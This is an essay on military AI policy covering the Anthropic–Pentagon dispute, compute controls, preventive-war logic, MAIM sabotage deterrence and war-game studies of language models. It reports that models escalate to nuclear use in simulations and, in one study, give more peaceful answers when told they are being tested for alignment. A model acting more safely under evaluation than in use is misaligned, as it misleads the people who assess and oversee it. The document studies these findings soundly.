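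On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the designation rests on a 2018 law about the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that the law requires no bad motive and that Anthropic shapes what Claude will do whenever it trains a new version. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law targeted deception and did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions.

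Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The Pentagon had already moved 90 percent of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by 10 September, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*.

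### What other developers accepted

OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the ban. Its contract lets the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* maintains that the deal cannot lead to autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. To prevent these uses, OpenAI relies largely on running the models only in the cloud, behind its own safety filters, and not installing them on devices such as drones. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the claim about surveillance "misleading at best".

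On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. The agreements permit "lawful operational use", according to the German broadcaster DW. Two months later, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from the Office of Senator Warren, criticized the Pentagon for releasing no meaningful information about what limits the contracts contained.

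### When the state is the customer

Private contracts are a weak way to limit military use of AI. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its terms, so the restrictions depended on the Pentagon's good faith. OpenAI's arrangement looks stronger because OpenAI runs the model in the cloud, where it can notice and block forbidden requests. But a model in the cloud can still choose a target and send its coordinates to a drone.

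The appeals court's reasoning also creates a problem for technical limits. If a supplier is a security risk because it can deny a product's function, then more effective safeguards make it easier for the government to exclude that supplier. The Pentagon has agreed to OpenAI's safeguards for now, but a later defence secretary could object to them.

A government can also change suppliers. The Pentagon needed about six months to move most of its classified work, which gave Anthropic limited bargaining power. If every leading developer insisted on the same two restrictions, the Pentagon would find them harder to replace, but it could still try to use the Defense Production Act or adapt a model with published weights.

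Some defenders of the Pentagon think a developer should not have this power at all. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses. The objection has merit because Americans can vote out a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei himself accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. His better argument was about whether the product is reliable enough for the intended use. A manufacturer that thinks its brakes will fail on a lorry may refuse to sell them for lorries, whoever the buyer is.

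The biggest weakness of a contract as a way to prevent war is that a foreign rival can learn almost nothing from it. The Pentagon released its 2025 agreements only after a lawsuit, with many passages blacked out. China cannot check whether American commanders follow such terms, has no say if the parties change them, and has no reason to impose similar terms on its own army.

Contracts could still help carry out a rule that states had already made. Contracts that allow "all lawful uses" currently permit autonomous weapons that pass the Pentagon's reviews, because American law and policy allow them. If the United States ratified a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, the same contracts would no longer permit them, without renegotiation. Developers that run their own models could then help enforce the ban. They would be applying their government's law rather than their own views, which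 would answer much of Thayer's objection.

### Monitoring military compute alone

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) proposes monitoring the compute used for military AI and exempting civilian developers, which is roughly the opposite of a military exemption. Fujimoto and Benz work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States but write in a personal capacity. Under their proposal, states would first agree which parts of a system inspectors could examine, such as its weights, code, training data or logs. Tamper-resistant equipment would then record how much compute each side used to develop military AI, as evidence that both were keeping to an agreed limit.

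The plan would spare hospitals that a general ceiling would restrict. But it depends on compute being more closely tied to specific risks in military systems than in AI generally, a hypothesis that Fujimoto and Benz say still needs testing. They want researchers to measure how compute affects autonomous weapons, tactical decisions and strategic planning. The hypothesis looks weak so far for autonomous weapons, because small drones need very little compute. It is more plausible for planning, where a headquarters may want the largest model it can get.

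The plan also needs a clear line between military and civilian training. The Pentagon's contracts show that an army can easily cross that line by adapting a model that a company developed for ordinary customers. Monitors at a military site would see only the last stage of training, which uses little compute. The 10<sup>25</sup> or more FLOP that made the model useful would have been used in a civilian data centre outside the agreement. To detect this, states would have to count a civilian model's training compute once an army adopts it, and developers would have to disclose that figure.

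### An "AI cartel"

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe start from this mixing of civilian and military AI. Their chapter appears in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from the RAND Corporation and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because military and civilian systems look alike. A state can pass off a military system as a civilian one, and an inspection thorough enough to tell them apart would expose military and commercial secrets. Nuclear inspectors avoid much of this difficulty because a visit to a power plant reveals little about a country's conventional forces.

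Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI easier to recognise before anyone tries to limit it. A small group of leading states and companies, which they call an "AI cartel", would agree to require military systems to use distinct hardware, verifiable watermarks or particular safety protocols. Companies would join because governments might pay more for compliant products, help with the costs, and shut non-members out of valuable markets.

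The Pentagon dispute supports the idea that companies respond to such incentives, since eight of them took the contracts. But the Pentagon was paying for quick access to commercial models, and a cartel would need it to pay for separation instead. An army that may use only marked hardware gives up cheap civilian parts, like the Jetson computers in Russian drones, and its enemy learns more about what it has. But an ordinary Jetson in the wreckage of a drone would then be evidence of a violation, whatever software it had been running. An unmarked model in a headquarters would be much harder to find, because there would be no wreckage to examine.

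Vaynman and Volpe also assume that the United States and China will stay close in AI and that outsiders will notice most breakthroughs because companies advertise them. If either government expected a decisive lead, it would have less reason to make its military systems visible. Even a successful cartel would only label military AI, so states would still have to agree on how much of it to allow.

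### Acting before release

Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, focus on the developer's decision about whether and how to release a model. They argue that frontier laboratories can change global security faster than governments can write rules, and that release decisions directly affect the danger from weapons of mass destruction. Controlling release decisions is attractive for combining the two approaches because each decision affects both civilian and military users.

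It works only if the developer can recognise a dangerous capability before release and competitors do not soon publish an equivalent. It also does more to keep a model from foreign armies than from the developer's own government. In April 2026, while Anthropic was fighting its ban in court, it announced a programme to use its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. The company had already briefed senior American officials on the model, and according to press reports that month, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to use it.

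## Does the danger come from the race for a decisive lead?

A government that expects a rival to overtake it permanently may act while it still can, by going to war, sabotaging the rival's AI projects, or skipping safety tests to speed up its own. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks this kind of rushing has already begun. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he argues that competition leads companies and states to cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences grow as models become more powerful. If this race is the main danger, the case for limiting chips and developers is much stronger than the case for limiting weapons.

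### Why a shift in power can cause a war

War destroys things that both sides value, so two rivals should normally prefer to divide whatever is in dispute. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) explains why they sometimes can't. A state that is growing stronger may promise to treat its rival fairly later, but once it is stronger, nobody can hold it to the promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) finds that this problem makes war certain when power shifts so fast that what the two sides save by not fighting can't make up for the shift.

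Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. Whoever wins a war in the first period keeps the whole prize in both, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. One state is declining, so it has a 70 percent chance of winning a war in the first period but only a 30 percent chance in the second.

- If it fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3.
- If it keeps the peace, the most its rival can give it now is the whole prize, worth 1. In the second period its threat to fight is worth only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so its stronger rival leaves it just that. The total is 1.2.

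The declining state therefore attacks, even though war leaves the two sides worse off by a combined 0.2. If its later chance of winning were 40 percent, peace would be worth 1.3 to it, the same as attacking. If the chance were any higher, it would prefer peace.

This example assumes that the rising state later takes everything it can. Powell's test instead allows it to be as generous as it can credibly promise to be. The rising state could get 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 by fighting in the second period, so it would never accept less, but it might leave its rival the other 0.4. Peace would then be worth 1.4 to the rival, and the war need not happen.

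| Declining state's later chance of winning | Value of fighting now | Value of peace with a grasping rival | Value of peace with a generous rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 40% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 30% | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Below 20 percent, even the most generous credible offer is too small. People who think this way worry about superintelligence because they expect it to shift power quickly and by about that much.

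As Fearon puts it, the declining state in this model fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect an invasion. China's leaders might expect an American government with superintelligence to dictate terms over Taiwan and trade without ever attacking them. Fearon's historical example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders were alarmed by Russia's growing military power. He doubts that this fear alone caused the war, since the German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, but it made them much more willing to risk one.

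Nuclear weapons make war far more destructive. If each side lost 2 by fighting instead of 0.1, the declining state could expect 1.4 − 2 = −0.6 from war, and even a very bad peace would be better. As long as each side can destroy the other's cities, a deliberate war over AI makes little sense. The race could still lead to violence if a state that is falling behind tries something much less destructive than war, such as sabotage, or comes to believe that its rival's AI will soon make its own nuclear weapons useless.

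### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base their strategy on the first possibility. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that a state that controls a superintelligence can dominate all the others, and a state that loses control of one puts everyone in danger. They therefore expect states to disable any rival project that gets close, and because every government can foresee this, none has much to gain from trying. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

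The attacks would begin with spying and covert sabotage. If these failed, a state could openly attack a data centre's computers or power supply over the internet, and as a last resort it could bomb the building. To keep the attacks from growing into a war, Hendrycks and his co-authors want the powers to make the steps clear in advance and build large data centres far from cities.

Critics doubt that a state would know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects that governments cannot reliably observe each other's progress. Satellites can photograph a new data centre but not a better training method. A government that waits for clear evidence may act too late, and one that acts on weak evidence may attack an ordinary commercial project. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty on superintelligence, examines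 what would have to change for the threat to deter. Any such scheme needs a stage of progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt in time.

Sabotage might also stop working. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most mental tasks at least as well as people), points out that attacks on particular projects would not stop algorithms and chips from improving, so a later project could succeed with fewer resources. It also warns that if developers learn to protect themselves against hackers and spies, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike, which would be dangerously unstable. Even before then, a government that expects its means of sabotage to become useless in two years has a reason to use them now, by the same logic that makes a declining state go to war.

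A third dispute is about who the aggressor would be. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". The AI Frontiers article replies that a bid for total dominance is the coercive act and sabotage is a form of self-defence. That is reasonable when a rival really is making such a bid. But an American company training its next commercial model would not see itself as bidding for dominance, and its government would probably treat an attack on the company as unprovoked.

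In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller argues that retaliation is hard to threaten when the victim can't prove who attacked. He adds that some attacks on AI projects require so few resources that a state might try them even with a poor chance of success, so good defences alone may not deter them.

Some of these critics would rather make sabotage pointless. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the American AI industry resilient enough to keep operating after an attack, much as forces that could survive a first strike stabilized the nuclear rivalry. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint. Restraint matters because protecting American laboratories does not reassure a Chinese government that fears what they are building, and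 may even alarm it more.

### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

A nuclear power deters attack because some of its weapons would survive a first strike. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest several ways superintelligence might end this deterrence. It could analyse sensor data well enough to make the oceans "transparent" and reveal missile submarines. It could track the lorries that carry mobile missiles, or improve missile defence enough to stop the few weapons that survived. A cyberattack on nuclear command might keep the victim from ordering retaliation.

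Fearon disagrees in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues. An attacker would have to destroy the submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks at almost the same moment, and it could never rehearse the attack under real conditions. If a rival had ten submarines at sea and the attacker had a 95 percent chance of sinking each one, there would still be a 40 percent chance that at least one survived. At 99 percent, the chance would be about 10 percent, still a large risk when one submarine can destroy many cities. The attacker's AI would also have to estimate these odds without data from a real attack.

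The defender can make the problem harder, and most of the methods need no advanced AI. It can build decoys, move its weapons at random, or keep submarines in places that enemy ships can't reach. Fearon repeats a colleague's suggestion of Lake Superior for the United States, Lake Baikal for Russia and Lake Qinghai for China. He also cites the researcher Edward Geist's argument that combining the data from so many sensors may be beyond any computer.

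He thinks missile defence is even less promising. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and a state that no longer trusted its missiles could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities or send them by sea. Russia's work on Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, seems partly a response to American missile defences.

Fearon recommends protecting command systems from cyberattack by isolating them more strictly from other networks and by combining encryption with printed tables of random codes. No advance in mathematics can break a code that is truly random and used only once. He adds that a cyberattack on command systems would probably disrupt them only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications returned.

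Fearon accepts that AI could improve the odds of a first strike against forces as they are now deployed, and that the victim's countermeasures could be slow, expensive and dangerous in themselves. He argues convincingly that a confident, planned attack would still be unlikely. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike first. A state with few submarines or poorly protected communications has the most to fear while it develops these countermeasures.

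Mueller stresses that a government might attack because it thinks its rival is close to a disarming capability, even if experts like Fearon are right that no such capability is possible. Brundage likewise warns that a state in this position could feel it had to strike first. Secret research makes it more likely that a state will misjudge its rival's progress, because outsiders have little evidence to check their fears against.

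Fearon allows that in a conventional war, a state with much better AI might disable an enemy's communications and missiles while protecting its own. He gives a Chinese attack on Taiwan as a case where better targeting could help. Nuclear weapons would still protect the American and Chinese mainlands, but they may do less to protect Taiwan. A temporary lead in AI could therefore be worth having in a war over Taiwan, even if it never let either power conquer the other.

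### Companies reach new capabilities first

During the Cold War, governments ran the nuclear laboratories and knew what was in them, but new AI capabilities now usually appear first inside companies, as with Anthropic's Mythos model. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. He wants the superpowers to agree on AI arms control, partly because it would ease the pressure on the companies.

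The US government has chosen to supervise its AI companies lightly. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress not to create a new body to regulate AI. In an order signed on 2 June, Trump asked some developers to submit powerful models for government review 30 days before release, but they may decline. Even if they all complied, the government would learn little about the models that a company uses only internally, perhaps for months, to write software or do research.

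A foreign government that fears a sudden American advance must therefore watch OpenAI and Anthropic as well as the Pentagon. It may also assume that American officials know more than they do, and mistake a company's decision to train a larger model for a government decision. Reports on large training runs could at least show both governments what the companies are doing.

### If no lead lasts

All of this assumes that reaching advanced AI first would give a state a large and lasting advantage. Many analysts doubt it. Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025) argues that the AI race has no clear finishing line, unlike the races to build an atomic bomb or land on the Moon, and that how widely a society uses AI is what counts. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), the former White House official David Edelman says that estimates of the American lead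 range from three to eighteen months. His colleague Kyle Chan thinks China's leaders are much less interested in AGI than in putting AI into factories, hospitals and government offices.

If Chan is right, China has less reason to attack an American laboratory. Mueller raises the possibility that Beijing would willingly let the Americans develop the technology first, steal or copy the results, and then try to use them better. In that case, sabotage would only delay the research Beijing hoped to copy.

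Armed forces may also be slow to turn a better model into better weapons. In *The Path of Most Resistance*, Dumbacher (2025) regards AGI as an information technology that has military effects only when someone builds it into aircraft, pipelines or other hardware. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Charles Ferguson (2026) thinks military power will depend on drone factories, data from real combat and the ability to reorganise an army, as well as on AI. A few months' lead in language models does not close the gap between American and Ukrainian drone production, for example. The Pentagon planned in December 2025 to raise production to 300,000 drones by 2027, while Ukraine expected to make ten million in 2026 alone.

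RAND analysts argue that countries that lose the race to develop advanced AI could still pull ahead later if they cope better with the accidents and disruption the technology causes.

This view seems right about drones and industry, where a new idea takes a long time to put into use. It is less reassuring about software. A model that finds a flaw in an enemy's network can be useful the same day, with no factory and little retraining, though the enemy can repair the flaw. *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2015) shows mathematically that even a slow decline in power can lead to war if it persists, sometimes after a delay. A government might tolerate being six months behind for years, then conclude that it will never catch up.

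A planned nuclear war to prevent an AI breakthrough looks unlikely. Sabotage, cyberattacks and rushed development look much more plausible, and they would become more dangerous if either government came to believe, rightly or wrongly, that the first state to build superintelligence would win permanently.

### Which controls would help, and which could provoke an attack

Limits on training compute address this danger most directly, because they can reduce the shift in power that a rival expects. Fearon notes that a rising state may have good reason to limit the sources of its new strength, because doing so can prevent an attack. For this reason, European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains. In the two-period example, peace becomes possible even with a greedy rival when the declining state's later chance of winning rises from 30 to 40 percent. A limit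 might therefore help without stopping AI progress altogether, if compute still largely determines what a model can do.

Openness could help even without a ceiling. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes a model by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro in which states gain power by investing in arms. If rivals can fully observe an investment that takes time to pay off, the threat of attack deters the state from making it. War occurs in the model only when there is some uncertainty about what the other side is building. This supports reporting large training runs, though peace in the model still depends on the threat of attack, and imperfect monitoring would leave some uncertainty.

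Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter for Kreps and colleagues that a faster and more transparent race might be safer than a slowdown. She thinks the greatest danger lies in the uncertain years before AGI, when governments can misjudge each other's progress. A ceiling without monitoring could prolong those years. But in Powell's model a fast shift in power makes war unavoidable, and companies in a hurry have little reason to be transparent. Slower progress with regular reports seems a better way to get the clarity she wants.

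Rules on weapons hardly affect this race. Even if a state keeps every launch under human control, a company there can still train a model that frightens a rival government. States would protect nuclear deterrence better by hiding their submarines, securing their communications and drilling for an attack on both, none of which requires an agreement.

A badly designed ceiling could provoke an attack. A government might rush to finish a large model before the ceiling took effect, and a rival might try to stop it. A cheat would also gain more from breaking a low ceiling than a high one, because everyone else's models would be further behind. Suspected cheating would therefore alarm other states more under a low ceiling, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues permits responses that include bombing. Gradual limits and early inspections would reduce these risks.

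Denying chips to one side is riskier in this respect because it lowers American fears of being overtaken by raising Chinese fears of being left behind. If American controls reduced China's later chance of winning from 40 to 30 percent, they would move China from the case where peace is tolerable to the case where a state without nuclear weapons would fight. Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that Germany and Japan were weak but rising states when they went to war, although standard models predict that a rising state will wait. Japan attacked in December 1941, a few months after the United States had cut off its oil.

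The comparison has limits. Unlike China, Japan faced an enemy without nuclear weapons. It was also running out of fuel its navy needed, whereas China can still make and smuggle some chips. So far China has responded to the controls with economic measures, and its apparent lack of interest in AGI gives it time. The risk would rise if Chinese leaders decided that the American lead was about to become permanent. American officials encourage that belief when they speak of an "AI arms race" that the United States "cannot lose", as Interior Secretary Doug Burgum has.

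## Does the danger come from AI in crises and battle?

Some wars start with a clash that neither government planned. People who worry most about these wars care less about who trains the best model than about how armed forces use the models they already have, including ordinary ones.

### Four routes to a wider war

Speed is one danger. If both sides let software return fire, the machines react to each other, and a skirmish can spread before an officer has time to stop it. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* mentions fears of such "flash wars", and CNAS (2021) reported that Chinese scholars had a similar idea, a battlefield "singularity" at which combat outpaces human control. None of this requires a frontier model. Since about 1980, warships have carried guns that automatically shoot at incoming missiles.

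Software can also raise a false alarm or pick the wrong target, and the other side may take the result for a deliberate attack. Lamberth and Scharre give an example that did not involve software, from August 1940. Britain and Germany had been avoiding each other's cities until German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler responded with the Blitz. A program that recognises ships or sorts radar tracks could cause a similar accident, and such programs usually run on small, specialised models.

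A third possibility is that commanders defer to a program's advice even when they have reason to doubt it. The size of the model involved depends on the kind of advice. A specialised program can list targets, but a general who wants to know what the enemy intends will probably ask the most capable general-purpose model available.

Finally, unmanned forces are cheap and put no crew at risk, so a government may send them where it would not send a crewed ship. CSET's *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* gives the example of uncrewed boats that try to deceive an enemy. Such boats need only small models, or none if they are steered by radio. But the loss of a drone is also easier to forgive. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike because, he said, killing an estimated 150 people would have been disproportionate.

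### War games with machines

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a war game in which people commanded partly autonomous forces. Players tried to show resolve by changing how much autonomy their machines had, and the machines' speed led to unintended escalation. RAND also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding an opponent's signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. One game can show that such escalation is conceivable, but not how likely it is.

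Later researchers let language models make the decisions. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, one model played eight invented countries for 14 days, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. They chose peaceful actions more often than violent ones, but most occasionally used extreme violence or nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz report that Xu and colleagues found in 2025 that 12 newer models behaved similarly, and that better reasoning did not prevent this.

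In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. To imitate accidents, the simulator occasionally replaced a side's choice with a more violent one and told only that side. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached each of three levels of escalation. "Tactical" refers to nuclear weapons used on the battlefield, and "strategic" to attacks on the enemy's homeland.

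| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Strategic nuclear threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached the tactical level in 95 percent of the games. This may overstate how often models used a weapon. Payne ranks a strategic threat above tactical use, so a model that jumped straight to the threat would apparently count too. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear moves, whether threats or attacks. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when losing.

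Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour the most. Without a deadline, it reached the tactical level in 17 percent of games and lost to every other model it faced, but with one it reached that level in every game and won three-quarters of them. Both of its all-out wars began when a simulated accident turned a lesser nuclear action into a full exchange, whereas Gemini chose its one all-out war. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

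Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much less nuclear use. They asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about crises. They varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of answers, but threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent. Models gave the same advice all five times for only 43 percent of crisis questions, and for 24 percent of questions a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers but not in others. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States.

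In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) made nuclear use as tempting as possible for nine models. The models advised a country in a game where the enemy could not retaliate, launching guaranteed victory, and the instructions never mentioned casualties. Five of the models launched in most or all runs, regardless of language. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of English runs and no Japanese runs when its side was already winning.

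All three of these studies tested GPT-5.2. It recommended nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' study, reached at least the tactical level in 64 percent of Payne's games, and launched in 93 to 100 percent of Touchent's runs. A defence ministry therefore cannot predict from any one of these figures how the model would behave in a crisis.

Careful instructions can make a model more cautious. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the experiment by Rivera and colleagues with a small model from the French company Mistral. When they told the model to list ways to de-escalate before each move, its average escalation score fell by 57 percent and it stopped using nuclear weapons. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. But they tested one model with ten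 runs per setting, and a hurried or hawkish officer could presumably push a model toward escalation just as easily.

Tests may also make models look safer than they are. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models how willing they were, from 0 to 100, to start a war under various conditions. The average score was 21, but it fell to 7 when he added one sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values, and every model's score went down.

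### How people compare

People escalate in war games too, so a model's record means little unless it is compared with a human one. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) put 48 teams, made up of 214 national security experts, through a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan, and had three GPT models simulate teams in the same crisis. The models chose about half of the 21 possible actions as often as the experts did. Where they differed, the models were not always more aggressive. They were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but two of the three were also more willing to let an AI weapon choose targets. The simulated teams hardly argued, and making every member a pacifist or an "aggressive sociopath" did not significantly change the outcome.

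*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models with teams of students in four classroom exercises. The models matched the students' choices 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round and only 16 to 33 percent in the second, as both groups chose harsher actions. A model that seems sensible at the start of a crisis may therefore be a poor guide to what people would do later.

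None of these experiments closely resembles real command. The models mostly chose from a fixed menu, and nobody reviewed their choices before they took effect. A real officer can ask for another satellite pass, and lawyers, allies or frightened colleagues can block a real order. A defence ministry would also give a model its own data and instructions, which could make it behave better or worse than the public version. The experiments show that current models can give violent or inconsistent advice, but whether that advice leads to violence depends on the people who receive it.

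### Do officers believe the machine?

Two incidents from the 1980s show that both trusting and distrusting automated systems can be dangerous. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, believed otherwise.

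Kahn and her colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. The cadets then received advice, sometimes wrong, from what they believed was either an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. They switched in 14 percent of trials, compared with 23 percent for 702 civilians of similar age and education who took the same test in 2022. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been thoroughly tested, but whether they believed it was a person or a program made little difference. Sensible officers should behave roughly this way. But Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

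A larger experiment found too little trust in AI rather than too much. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested a realistic copy of a military targeting program on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They tended to distrust its recommendations, especially when a strike might kill many civilians, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). They distrusted it less when it explained its reasoning. Simulations by the Australian Army Research Centre also suggested that people may ignore a program's advice entirely.

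These results weaken the claim that officers will approve whatever a computer suggests. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* still treats over-reliance as the chief risk when people and machines work together, and that may be true in long campaigns. A volunteer judging a few strikes for researchers has more reason to think about each one than a tired officer reviewing hundreds. Kahn and colleagues also cite earlier findings that people make more errors of over-reliance when a program is almost always right. Better software could therefore produce more deference, which would make its rare mistakes harder to catch.

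### Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

Armed forces already rely on such software in war. Ukraine's Delta, GisArta and Kropyva programs combine reports from battlefield sensors and offer recommendations. The American equivalent, the Maven Smart System, helps staff identify targets. Kahn and colleagues cite a study in which 20 people using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, American commanders reportedly used Maven to get information in minutes instead of hours or days, which helped them attack thousands of targets in a short time.

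Israel's use of two programs in Gaza, Gospel and Lavender, is well established, but how it used them is disputed. *Black Box Warfare* repeats reports that Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets early in the campaign and that many operators approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the 20-second claim was probably wrong. In their view, Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had decided to accept before a strike. If so, the danger to civilians came more from the commanders' rules than from blind faith in the program.

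The clearest known case of harm is still the Russian drone attack in Zaporizhzhia, and even there it is unclear whether the drone's software made a mistake or did what the Russians wanted. An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) raises the separate concern that these programs increase the number and speed of lawful attacks. This can make a war much more destructive even if every recommendation is correct.

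No AI error is publicly known to have started a war between states or drawn another state into one. But these three wars are a poor test, because the fighting had already begun for other reasons. A better test would be a peacetime standoff in which each side used software to monitor the other's forces. Maven might also make war more likely even without errors, if a government that can hit thousands of targets within days expects a quick victory. There is no public evidence that such an expectation influenced the decision to attack Iran.

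### What rules on use could prevent

A ceiling on training compute would do little about most of these dangers.

| Route to escalation | Rule on use that could help | Effect of a compute ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Machines reacting to machines | Human approval before any return strike, except against incoming missiles | Almost none |
| False warning or faulty targeting | Confirmation by two kinds of sensor, and a hotline for reporting accidents | Almost none for small specialised models |
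| Deference to advice | Training, time to decide and access to the original evidence | Slows future advisers but leaves current ones in use |
| Cheap unmanned forces | Minimum distances between patrols and advance notice of exercises | Almost none |

Rules on military use work best against the speed of AI. If a person must approve every return strike, two machines cannot start a war by themselves. The Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent described it, might require such approval for major operations, but escalation is more likely to begin with a small clash, such as one patrol boat firing on another.

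Officers' deference to AI advice is much harder to regulate, because a promise of human involvement does not prevent it and many existing rules overlook it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover programs that only analyse intelligence, suggest targets or rank a commander's options. The Pentagon could close that gap without other countries' agreement. A compute ceiling could also help most here, since future general-purpose models may give advice that officers find harder to doubt.

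Limits on autonomy would also do little about the danger from cheap forces, because a drone with a remote pilot is just as expendable as one without. An agreement on how close ships and aircraft may come to each other would help more, and each side could see whether the other kept to it.

Restraint also carries risks. A warship under missile attack may not have time to wait for human approval. If states kept drones away from a disputed border, a government might have to risk a pilot or go without surveillance, and without it the government may assume the worst. The *Vincennes* crew needed to pay more attention to their computer, and a ban on AI in warning systems could remove a useful check on frightened people. It makes more sense to restrict the actions software can start than the information it can examine. A program could then identify forty approaching boats as fishing vessels, or even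 mistake them for attackers, but it could not sink them.

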